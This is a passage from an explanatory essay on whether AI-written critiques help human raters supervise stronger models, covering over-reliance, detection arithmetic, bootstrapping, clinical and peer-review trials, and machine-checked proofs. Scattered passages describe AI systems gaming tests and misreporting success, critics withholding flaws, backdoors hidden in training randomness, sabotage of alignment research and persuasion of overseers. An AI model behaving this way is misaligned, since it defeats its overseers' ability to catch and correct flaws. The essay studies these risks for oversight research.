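The fact-checking study is the closest to critique assistance, because its assistant also assessed another model's output. A verdict of "inaccurate" with reasons is much like a critique. But Jain and colleagues did not report separately on accurate sentences that the assistant rejected and inaccurate ones that it approved, so their results can't show whether raters accept wrong rejections as readily as wrong approvals.

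The tendency to accept plausible reasons probably carries over to critiques, since it appeared with several kinds of help and despite explicit warnings. The size of the losses probably does not carry over, because a rater who sees an alleged flaw has a specific claim to check, which may protect him better than a bare verdict would. The result for evidence suggests that critiques may be safer when they quote a source that settles the point. CriticGPT's comments quote the code under review, which shows the rater where to look but does not prove that the code is wrong.

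Over-reliance also changes an earlier calculation. The formula E = (1 − D₀) × c × a assumed that critiques never make a rater miss a flaw he would have found alone. Without that assumption,

E = (1 − D₀) × c × a − D₀ × (1 − c) × s

where D₀, c and a are, as before, the unassisted detection rate, the share of flaws the critic names and the share of its true critiques that the rater accepts. The new term, s, applies to flaws that the rater would have found alone but the critic misses, and is the share of these that he now misses too. For simplicity, c is the same for flaws he would and would not have found.

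Suppose D₀ is 40 per cent, c is 60 per cent and a is 95 per cent. Let s be 44 per cent, the proportion by which accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell in the study by Shi and colleagues. The assistance effect is then 27 points, which looks excellent even though raters now find only 22 per cent of the flaws the critic misses, down from 40 per cent. Training on their judgements tends to leave those flaws in place.

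Researchers could estimate this loss from the data that Saunders and colleagues released, by comparing how often assisted and unassisted raters found the planted flaws that no critique mentioned. There would be few such cases, but even a rough estimate would be more informative about over-reliance than the overall rise in detection.

### Better assistants and rarer errors

Research on people working with AI more generally suggests that the problem grows as the AI improves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Working together beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the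 AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When it was identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

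These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update by the same researchers, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allow the second comparison.

Human supervision can be useful even when the person is less accurate than the AI, because a developer may want a person's judgement while nobody yet knows whether to trust the AI. But that judgement only helps if the person catches some of the AI's errors. In the 2024 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI was better than they were. A growing assistance effect could therefore mean that people are deferring to a better assistant and contributing less of their own judgement.

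A good assistant may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It also reports that when a supposed AI gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

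Rare errors give raters few chances to learn caution. A rater who judges 50 items will encounter about ten errors if the assistant is wrong on 20 per cent of items, but if it is wrong on 1 per cent, about 60 per cent of such raters will encounter none. Rare errors also make average accuracy less informative. At a 1 per cent error rate, raters' accuracy on the items the assistant gets wrong could fall from 60 to 20 per cent and their overall accuracy would drop by only 0.4 percentage points, which few studies could detect.

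The figures from the fact-checking study show how this could mislead a developer. Suppose each group stayed as accurate as it was in the study, both when the assistant was right and when it was wrong, but the assistant became right on 95 per cent of items. People who saw its reasoning and verdicts would average 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for those who saw only evidence and 71 per cent for those working alone. The developer would probably choose to show verdicts, even though people who saw them would catch the smallest share of the assistant's errors. If the remaining errors were also harder to spot, that share would probably fall further.

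OpenAI's contractors were already used to judging model outputs, so inexperience probably explains less of their benefit from critiques than it would for newcomers. How they use a critic could still change over months of daily work. They might learn to recognise its usual false alarms and judge more accurately, or they might rely on it to find flaws and catch fewer of the ones it misses.

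## The argument from present studies to superhuman systems

Getting from critique experiments to the supervision of superhuman systems takes an argument with at least five premises:

1. Critiques help raters find flaws in the outputs of present models.
2. Confirming a flaw stays easier than finding it as tasks get harder.
3. Critics keep pace with author models.
4. Critics report the flaws they find.
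5. Raters can tell true critiques from false ones.

If all five premises hold, raters with critics could catch many of the flaws in a superhuman system's work. If each of the last four had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be 41 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because the premises tend to hold or fail together. For example, a critic that explains flaws clearly makes them easier to confirm and makes true critiques easier to recognise.

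### The evidence for each premise

The first premise would be false if critiques only led raters to accept more complaints. The planted flaws make that unlikely, so the premise is fairly well supported, at least for OpenAI's contractors and similar tasks. It is less clear why the critiques helped. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2022 summary study, suggested two possible reasons in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The contractors may not have been very careful, or models that aren't very smart may still be good at noticing random flaws. If carelessness was the reason, the result is weak evidence that critiques would help on tasks where careful people fail.

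The second premise would be false for outputs whose flaws take as much work to confirm as to find. Leike argues that judging is easier than producing in many areas. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and most spectators can tell who is winning a match. He also lists exceptions, such as signatures, which are harder to authenticate than to write as one's own. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need expensive laboratory equipment to check the ingredients, and many poor products are sold.

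His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees judging the same papers still agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. But if the conference accepts about a quarter of papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and agreement doesn't show that the committees were right.

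Leike acknowledges that outputs designed to mislead may be much harder to judge. In his example, a malicious AI plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone can trigger later) in a new model by controlling only the randomness in its training. An evaluator who didn't know this was possible would miss the flaw in the training code. A critic could identify the trick, but the evaluator would still have to confirm that random-looking numbers weren't random. The second premise is therefore well supported for ordinary work but much less so for work optimised to pass review.

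The third premise would be false if the flaws left in author models' work became harder to find faster than critics got better at finding them, or if critics increasingly shared the author models' errors. Critics kept pace on summaries, but contests between models gave mixed results, and no experiment has measured the trend with assisted raters.

The fourth premise would be false if critics withheld flaws or couldn't put them into words. Leike was surprised by how small the measured gap between recognising and stating flaws was, and wrote that OpenAI had since struggled to demonstrate the problem cleanly. It worried him that the gap didn't shrink in larger models. He also imagines a system that can predict how a new drug will affect the body but can't explain why. A critic with the same kind of intuition would have nothing to show a rater. For code that depends on such an intuition, Leike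 answers that the critic can point out the missing evidence and people can throw the code away. This is safe but discards good work, and the loss grows as the system's understanding moves beyond what people can check. There is moderate evidence that critics can state what they notice, but hardly any about critics with a reason to withhold flaws, because the 2022 critic had learned only to imitate contractors.

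The fifth premise has the weakest support. It would be false if raters accepted convincing false critiques about as often as true ones, and in several studies people who received wrong advice did worse than people working alone. Failure could also be abrupt. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest that debate between AI systems may work only when the human judge is above some threshold of ability, because arguments that help a strong judge correct mistakes would amplify a weak judge's biases. They describe this as only an intuition, but majority voting does have such a threshold. If 101 people vote independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time when each person is right 55 per cent of the time, but only about 16 per cent of the time when each is right 45 per cent of the time. With a threshold like this, good results on easy tasks would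 be weak evidence of success on slightly harder ones.

### A simple model of detection

The following model illustrates how the premises combine, and is not a forecast. A flaw survives only if the rater would miss it alone and the critique fails to rescue him, so

assisted detection = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − q)

where d is the unassisted detection rate and q is the chance that a critique reveals a flaw the rater would have missed and that he accepts it. This q is the c × a of the earlier formula for the assistance effect, which was about 25 per cent for the planted flaws in 2022.

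| Case | d | q | Assisted detection | Assistance effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in 2022 | 27% | 25% | 45% | 18 points |
| Much harder flaws, same q | 2% | 25% | 26% | 24 points |
| Much harder flaws, half the q | 2% | 12% | 14% | 12 points |
| q needed to match 2022 | 2% | 44% | 45% | 43 points |
| q needed to catch 90% | 2% | 90% | 90% | 88 points |

In the second case, the assistance effect has grown by 6 points, but supervision has become worse. Assisted raters now miss 74 of every 100 flaws instead of 55.

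As d approaches zero, assisted detection approaches q, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the critic and on whether raters believe it. The last three premises each affect q, which is the product of the chances that the critic notices the flaw, that it reports what it notices, and that the rater accepts the report. The 2022 value could come from chances of 50, 70 and 70 per cent, for example. Suppose a stronger critic notices 90 per cent of flaws and still reports 70 per cent of those, but the flaws are so technical that raters accept only 20 per cent of true reports. Then q falls to about 13 per cent, roughly half its earlier value.

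The 2022 value of q is also uncertain. The rough interval for the gain, 4 to 32 points, corresponds to a q of about 5 to 44 per cent. With d at 2 per cent, assisted raters would find from 7 to 45 per cent of flaws, even if q stayed the same on harder work. The model also leaves out over-reliance, which would lower these figures.

### What weak tests can establish

Experiments can be useful even when nobody expects their results to hold elsewhere. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that researchers often run artificial experiments to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen at all. The critique studies did both. They tested recursive reward modelling's prediction that a model's help can improve people's evaluations, and they showed that critiques can at least help people find flaws. If critiques had failed even on short summaries,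 the approach would have looked much less promising.

Mook adds that artificial conditions can sometimes make a generalisation more convincing. This partly applies here, because the critic helped people even though it was no more capable than they were and the task wasn't hard. We might expect a better critic to help more on harder tasks, where people need more help. But some of the artificial conditions favoured the critic. For example, Saunders and colleagues chose long passages, and most flaws were easy to confirm.

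In 1999, Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research in psychology on 38 topics and found a lot of agreement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. This is some reason to trust laboratory results in general, but it is weak evidence about superhuman AI because the field studies didn't involve systems more capable than any person.

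Weak tests can also expose problems early. Irving and Askell proposed studying debate before AI systems could debate well, by having people play the systems' parts. In an informal trial on theoretical computer science, two experts, one of them lying, debated in front of a layperson. The layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve certain logic problems, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several people who later read the transcript all identified the honest expert. Two debates on different topics can't establish that the judge's questions made the difference, but the first revealed a likely fault in the design with little effort.

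Irving and Askell also note that a failed test gives researchers time to try other methods, or governments time to slow dangerous development. Leike similarly compares present systems to a game's easy mode. People who can't win on easy mode shouldn't expect to win on hard mode, and even those who can may still lose on hard mode.

### Supervising one generation at a time

Leike's goal is to align a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. Its most urgent task would be to make its successor better aligned than itself. In this approach, often called bootstrapping, each generation has to help supervise only the next, so supporters of critique assistance need not claim that today's critics could help supervise a vastly superhuman system.

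In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike divides the tasks in recursive reward modelling into levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, and tasks at each higher level with an assistant from the level below. Writing a large program could be a level-two task if an assistant points out bugs that people can confirm. If proving a bug takes a complicated test case, people may need another assistant to check it, which would make writing the program a level-three task. Leike thinks level two alone would get researchers very far, because it includes all alignment research whose flaws people could confirm once someone pointed them out.

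He says a core open problem is knowing which level a task is on, and therefore when to trust the assistant. A model might be better at this than its supervisors. If training can supervise only level three, the model could recognise a level-four task and act without constraint on it.

Bowkis and colleagues set out a similar plan, in which human researchers work with one generation of AI agents to assess whether the next is safe to deploy. The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, because nobody finds a way to align the next generation, or because convincing research contains errors that nobody notices. Developers would know the plan had failed only in the second case.

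Repeated checks help only if later ones can catch what earlier ones missed. Suppose a flaw carries over from one generation to the next, and each check has a 30 per cent chance of catching it. If the checks are independent, the chance that the flaw survives ten of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If every critic inherits the same blind spot, the later critics miss any flaw the first one missed, so the chance stays at 70 per cent.

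Scientists have often eventually corrected shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but the field gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on the same process, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers a shared mistake.

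In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, David Krueger, a co-author of the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling, questions how bootstrapping could start. He compares it to mathematical induction, which proves a statement for the first case and then proves that each case implies the next. He argues that nobody has yet built a safe assistant to be the first case. The reasoning is then circular, because the new system counts as safe only if we assume its assistant was.

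One possible reply, from a commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, is that current models are already "pretty smart and very aligned" and can monitor the next generation. That seems too generous, since Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. Critique assistance doesn't need a wholly trustworthy critic, because raters can reject bad critiques. But the first critic must at least report flaws reliably, because raters can't check critiques it never writes.

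### The sceptics and the replies

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky gives several reasons why a successful safety test can be misleading. He calls one the lab mice problem. AI systems at the time were not capable enough to deceive and manipulate people in the ways that worried him, so studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice. He considered the problem temporary and suggested deliberately training models to deceive, so that researchers could study the behaviour while it was still fairly harmless.

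The problem has become smaller since then. Models now cheat on tests and falsely report success without anyone training them to do so, and researchers can study how well critics expose this. Researchers still lack a system that is much better than humans at getting people to believe what it chooses. Karnofsky's "first contact" problem concerns systems like that, which might work together so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless, and might be able to say exactly what would get people to serve the systems' goals. Such systems could make the fourth and fifth premises false at the same time, and no experiment on present models can rule this out.

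He also compares AI systems with Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who concealed his doping for years. If researchers change a model's training and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest or better at hiding its deception. Critique studies have the same difficulty with natural flaws. If raters used to find 20 flaws in 100 outputs and now find 10, the model might be making half as many flaws, or raters might be catching half as many.

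*Truth and Advantage*, a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, describes a failure that involves no deception during testing. In its example, developers don't want an AI to learn that the Earth is round. The AI isn't hiding anything, but as it gets smarter it gets better at inferring truths from small hints, and eventually infers this one. Similarly, a critic might report flaws honestly until it became capable enough to work out that some other policy served its goals better. Earlier tests would have correctly found it honest but given no warning of the change.

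John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a more general objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* A client who outsources work he can't judge may not get what he wanted, and may not notice. In one example, someone asks GPT-3 whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. GPT-3 isn't trying to deceive the user, but it isn't giving its best guess either, and the user doesn't realise this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has similarly argued that if people can't tell good alignment research from bad, training an AI on their approval will teach it to produce whatever they approve of.

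People successfully outsource intellectual work all the time, which is one reply to Wentworth. They can often tell that a job is done properly without being able to do it themselves, but they also rely on reputations, competitors' opinions and seeing how things turn out. With a superhuman system, they may not be able to wait for the outcome.

Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution independently. This shows that it would be terrible for purely human research too if the second premise were false, but not that the premise is true. People may also be better at judging a colleague's honest argument than one that training has optimised for their approval.

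Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is somewhat reassured that poor evaluation also holds back research on making AI more capable, which gives companies strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation. But he adds that mistakes may matter less in other fields, and that progress there may come too late to help with alignment.

Krueger also worries that this research may help companies build systems nobody should build yet. He would rather make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel able to judge unaided. One commenter replied that the danger comes mainly from training smarter models, whatever tasks people give them, and that discouraging work on supervising complex tasks would be counterproductive. Krueger does think assisted judgement could be useful as a second safety filter, with developers deploying a system only if both unaided and assisted people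 conclude that it is safe. This would catch some of the flaws that raters find alone but overlook after reading a critic's list, but it would also reject more good systems.

### When failures are more informative than successes

Irving and Askell worry mainly about experiments that make a method look successful when it isn't. They suggest that a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expect alignment to get harder as systems improve. This reasoning is sound if every relevant condition gets worse. But in critique assistance the critic also gets better, so a failed experiment may be due more to a weak critic than to a flawed method.

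Suppose a developer thinks a method has a 50 per cent chance of working on superhuman systems. A method that would work passes an easy test 95 per cent of the time, and one that wouldn't passes 70 per cent of the time. A pass raises the developer's estimate only to 58 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 14 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance that the assistant in the test is too weak for any method to pass. A pass still raises the estimate to 58 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to 45 per cent, so negative results lose most of their advantage.

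Saunders and colleagues' work contains two failures of this kind. First, small models couldn't use critiques to improve their summaries, though larger models could. The small models did exceptionally badly when the researchers forced them to revise. Second, human-written critiques helped in the abandoned comparison experiment, so the weak result for the model's critiques was a poor reason to give up on the method.

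The history of debate experiments is less clear. The early debates about stories were unsuccessful, but people wrote the arguments, so weak AI cannot explain the failure. If the later debates succeeded because the judges couldn't see the stories, the early failure still applies to people who have the text but little time to read it.

Failures that come from the raters are more likely to persist. Irving and Askell expect some findings about people to remain useful even as the algorithms change, since people won't change with them. If raters defer to a confident but mistaken assistant, a more persuasive assistant will probably make the problem worse. If raters reject true critiques because they don't understand them, a critic that only finds more flaws won't help, but one that explains flaws better might. Training can also improve raters, so these failures need not be permanent.

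Irving and Askell also hope that comparisons will hold up better than absolute results. A study may poorly predict how often a method will work on advanced AI but still correctly show that one method beats another. But rankings can change too. Evidence ranked above verdicts in the fact-checking study, and that ranking would change if the assistant became much more accurate.

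## What a stronger study would include

Researchers could fix most of the weaknesses in the critique experiments, though some fixes are expensive. This table lists proposed requirements, and no published critique experiment appears to meet all of them.

| Weakness | Requirement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of rater | Many raters at several levels of expertise, judging the same items | Specialists' pay |
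| Author model and critic change together | Every author model paired with every critic | Three of each make nine combinations |
| Short outputs | Outputs that take hours to review | Far fewer judgements for the same money |
| Planted flaws, or natural flaws that someone had already caught | Newly found natural flaws, with planted ones for comparison | Many more outputs to search for errors |
| Little evidence on bad critiques | Some critiques that are wrong or misleading on purpose | Fewer judgements left for measuring the critic's normal benefit |
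| Unknown effects of practice | The same raters over many weeks | Raters who drop out |
| Many possible analyses | A public analysis plan, filed before data collection | Very little |

People's time is the largest expense. Shi and colleagues paid online raters $15 for a session of about an hour, and a research mathematician or senior programmer would cost several times that. Suitable items are also scarce. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty existing datasets and kept eight, partly because models were already close to perfect on many of the others.

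A stronger study would include deliberately misleading critiques, because a good critic is seldom wrong and researchers would find few natural mistakes to examine. For each item, they could randomly assign some raters to see the critic's honest critiques and others to see critiques from the same model after it was instructed to skip the real flaw and object to something sound. Because both groups would judge the same item, any difference in accuracy would come from the critiques.

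### What to measure

A study should report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that raters reject. Suppose critiques raise detection from 50 to 70 per cent and false alarms from 10 to 40 per cent. If half the outputs are flawed, raters' accuracy falls from 70 to 65 per cent. If only one in ten is flawed, it falls from 86 to 61 per cent. False alarms therefore affect accuracy more as the models that write the outputs improve and fewer outputs are flawed.

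Researchers should also split accuracy by whether the critic was right, and record how long each judgement takes. Time matters because a developer could spend the same money on more unassisted labels. If raters' mistakes are random, the number of votes needed for a reliable majority is proportional to

a(1 − a) / (a − ½)²

where a is the accuracy of one vote. Raising a from 70 to 75 per cent cuts this figure from 5.25 to 3, so 100 assisted labels are worth 175 unassisted ones. If critiques doubled the time per label, the developer would do better without them. But collecting more labels doesn't help with mistakes that nearly all unassisted raters make, and those are the ones critiques are supposed to fix.

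A stronger study would measure, above all, the quality of the trained model. Researchers would train one copy of a model on assisted labels and another on unassisted labels, with the same number of paid rater hours behind each set. They would score both copies on questions with known answers that neither had seen in training. Repeating the training several times on each set would show how much of the difference was due to chance. New raters would also judge the trained models' outputs with the help of the same critic, to measure how often they catch the flaws that survive training.

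### Large trials in peer review and clinics

Randomised trials of AI feedback can be much larger than the critique experiments. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes one at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews of submitted papers for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted private comments on it. Most of the comments were requests to make a vague criticism more specific.

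Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control group. That comparison slightly overstates the system's effect, since it leaves out the 3,521 selected reviews that received no comments, usually because the system found nothing to improve. If the writers of those reviews revised at the control group's rate, about 24 per cent of the whole selected group made revisions, and the effect is between 14 and 15 percentage points instead of 17.

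Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, though these pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between papers with at least one selected review (32.3 per cent) and the rest (30.8 per cent). Nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, so the trial can't show whether reviewers judged them more accurately. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $11,000 in total.

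Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, tested a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks a patient's record for problems as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light if it has advice, and a red light that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, across 39,849 visits. Penda had assigned clinicians to the two groups at random within each of 15 clinics.

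A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing who had used the tool. They found that clinicians who had it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. When language models graded the visits instead, the improvement looked bigger. GPT-4.1's grades, for example, showed 22 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

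A second randomised trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians in 2025. Physicians again rated the notes of clinicians with the tool more highly. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool, compared with 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with an uncertainty interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

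The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2 to 1 per cent, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

In all three trials, the AI helped people with their own work, which they could then revise. A rater in a critique experiment instead judges a model's work, which training may have selected for its ability to pass raters' checks. The size of the benefit in these trials is therefore a poor guide to how much AI help would improve supervision, but some of the methods carry over.

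Penda also ran its tool in "shadow mode" for the control group, logging every alert without showing it to the clinician. Researchers could likewise log a critic's output without showing it to unassisted raters. They would then know which flaws the critic would have pointed out to those raters, and could compare assisted and unassisted raters on the flaws it missed.

The first Penda study also suggests allowing time for training. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer red alerts unresolved than the control group would have. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and they began to act on more alerts. A one-day critique experiment might miss a similar benefit. But coaching people to follow alerts could increase over-reliance, so a critique study should include misleading critiques both before and after any training.

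### Correct answers without experts

Once author models do better work than experts, experts can no longer supply the ground truth. A study could instead wait for the outcome, as the second Penda trial did. For example, an author model could write a report predicting which of two training methods will work better on a larger model. Raters would judge the report, and the developer would later train the larger model to check the prediction.

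Whether a prediction comes true is a noisy measure of the reasoning behind it. Suppose half of the reports are soundly reasoned, and predictions come true for 80 per cent of sound reports and 50 per cent of unsound ones. If critiques make raters 10 points better at separating sound reports from unsound ones, raters will look only about 3 points better at separating true predictions from false ones. Detecting the 3-point improvement would take roughly nine times as many reports as detecting the 10-point one.

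The truth can also take many years to emerge. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists mistakes in published proofs, including one in a 2004 security proof for OCB2, an encryption method that became an international standard. In 2018 two researchers found the error and described practical attacks on the method.

Researchers could also withhold information from the judge that would settle the question. In some debate experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. To make the ground truth unavailable to the experts, researchers should also withhold the deciding information from the author model and the critic.

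A clinical trial in Nigeria came close to this. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics. Each worker examined a patient, drafted a care plan, and could revise it after reading a language model's comments. A physician examined the same patient separately and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests.

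The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, and said after 95 per cent of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 selected patients from the written notes, and the result depended heavily on who did the rating.

| Who rated the plans | Plans with an error, before the model's comments | Change after the comments |
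|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | 63% | −16 points |
| Physicians who had seen the same 59 patients | 93% | −4 points, not significant |
| Physicians who had seen the patients, main sample | 64% | −1 point, not significant |

Laboratory tests also showed no significant rise in the number of conditions that the workers' plans would have detected. The academics may have been right about some patients, since they had more training and much of the disagreement concerned the long-term risks of high blood pressure. But they had only the written notes. If a health worker missed a symptom, neither the model nor the academics would know about it. A critic that reads only an agent's final report has the same limitation, and so does a rater who scores the critic against that report.

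This trial also shows the value of registering an analysis plan. For the first few weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan before the revised one, and physicians tended to judge whichever plan they saw first more harshly. When Abaluck and colleagues discovered the error, they publicly registered a decision to analyze physicians' ratings only from later visits. Readers can therefore be confident that the researchers didn't choose the cut-off after seeing which dates gave the better result.

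Researchers could also check raters' consistency, which requires no outside information. They could have the author model argue for a claim in one output and against it in another, then show the two outputs to different raters. If raters approve both outputs in 20 of 100 such pairs, at least 20 of their 200 verdicts are wrong, even if nobody knows which. The true number of errors could be higher, because raters who share a false belief can be consistent, and a critic that reinforces the belief would make them look better.

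### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics can provide firmer answers because a computer can check proofs written in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel verifies every step, whether or not any person could have found or followed the proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the company's agents proved 30,300 theorems on the way to that result, and the finished proof had 13 million lines of code.

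Researchers can now study author models that are better than the raters and, on some problems, better than any mathematician. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that OpenAI released 719 manuscripts on some of the field's hardest problems in a single month. No such material existed for experiments on superhuman work in 2022.

The kernel checks only the formal version, so someone still has to confirm that it means the same as the original. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) calls this the semantic gap, and notes that recent formal proofs are too large for any one person to read and check in full. A critique experiment can reduce the problem by asking about single steps, because a mathematician can check one sentence against one formal statement much more easily than a book against millions of lines of code.

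Formalisation also exposes naturally occurring flaws that expert readers have missed. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Bernstein reports that Axiom found counterexamples to more than 30 published claims related to the theorem. In its own account, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom describes most of the errors it found as minor.

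Mistakes that specialists overlooked for years could make good test items. Raters would read passages from the original papers, some containing a claim now known to be false and others containing claims that Lean has confirmed. The experiment would show whether critiques help people find such mistakes, which experiments using planted or previously caught flaws can't show.

Thirty flawed passages is a small sample. If the benefit of critiques varied between passages with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of passages alone would give the average benefit a margin of error of about 7 points. A critic model released after October 2026 may have been trained on the list of errors. The errors are also human ones, which may differ from those a model would make.

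Other projects could supply more items. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes the formalisation of a hundred-page proof behind a major result in quantum computing theory. The agents found and repaired two faulty conditions in the published theorem and several errors in the preceding calculations. The project's public history records the failures and repairs, so researchers could recover the original mistakes. A successful formalisation doesn't prove that the published argument was sound, because the agents may have repaired it along the way.

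Mathematics may be a poor guide to tasks without crisp answers. A critic who finds a counterexample can state it, and a rater with the right training can often check it by calculation. No similar check exists for an overall judgement that a system is safe enough to release. Requiring machine-checkable answers also tends to select flaws that are easy to confirm, as with the artificial tasks of 2022. If critique assistance failed in mathematics, that would therefore be a bad sign for less clearly defined tasks, but success would be only modest evidence about them. A smaller parallel study could use research reports and wait for the outcomes.

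### A worked design

This proposed design is for mathematics and uses round numbers. It has three author models from successive generations and three critics, one built on each author model. The researchers first measure every model's ability on separate problems with machine-checked answers, then choose models that are roughly evenly spaced in ability.

Each author model supplies 200 written proofs that take about two hours to review. Of these, 80 contain a natural flaw, 20 contain a planted flaw and 100 are sound. Agents translate each step of a proof into Lean. A proof counts as flawed if the agents can prove that one of its steps is false, and as sound if they can prove every step as written. The researchers exclude proofs that the agents can't settle and report how many they excluded. The strongest model will make the fewest errors, so it should ideally get harder problems.

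There are 120 raters, made up of 40 people with mathematics degrees, 40 doctoral students and 40 research mathematicians. They work under five conditions:

- no help
- a list of general reminders, as long as a typical set of critiques
- critiques from critic 1, 2 or 3, making three conditions

The reminders show how much of any benefit comes just from making raters look again. In the three critic conditions, one in five sets of critiques is deliberately misleading, and raters know this can happen.

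One rater from each group judges each proof under each condition, and nobody sees the same proof twice. With 600 proofs, five conditions and three groups, that makes 9,000 judgements. Each rater makes 75 of them over ten weeks, spending two weeks in each condition in a random order. Raters have worked under only one condition in the first two weeks, so comparing the conditions on that data alone avoids any influence from earlier ones.

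The raters decide whether each proof is sound and, if not, identify the false step. A flaw counts as detected only if they identify the right one. The researchers then fit a simple formula to the results from honest critiques:

ln[D₁ / (1 − D₁)] = μ − h × a + k × c

In this formula, a is the level of the author model, c is the level of the critic, and the constant μ sets the overall level. D₁, h and k have the same roles as before, except that h and k now apply to the log odds. The invented results below fit the formula with h = 0.6 and k = 0.5.

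| Author model | No help | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40% | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| Level 2 | 27% | 45% | 58% | 69% |
| Level 3 | 17% | 31% | 43% | 55% |

When the author model and critic improve together, assisted detection falls slowly, from 60 to 58 to 55 per cent. We could not separate h from k using those matched pairs alone. A developer needs to know both, for example to decide whether to spend more on critics or to hold back a new author model until a better critic is ready.

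The researchers would then test their formula at level 4. Before anyone judges a proof from the fourth author model, they would publish the formula, their analysis code and their predictions. With these numbers, they would predict a detection rate of 53 per cent for raters assisted by a level-4 critic and 10 per cent for raters working alone. If flaws vary a lot in difficulty, sampling error in the first three levels and in the new test would give the first figure a range of about 40 to 65 per cent. They would also predict the false-alarm rate.

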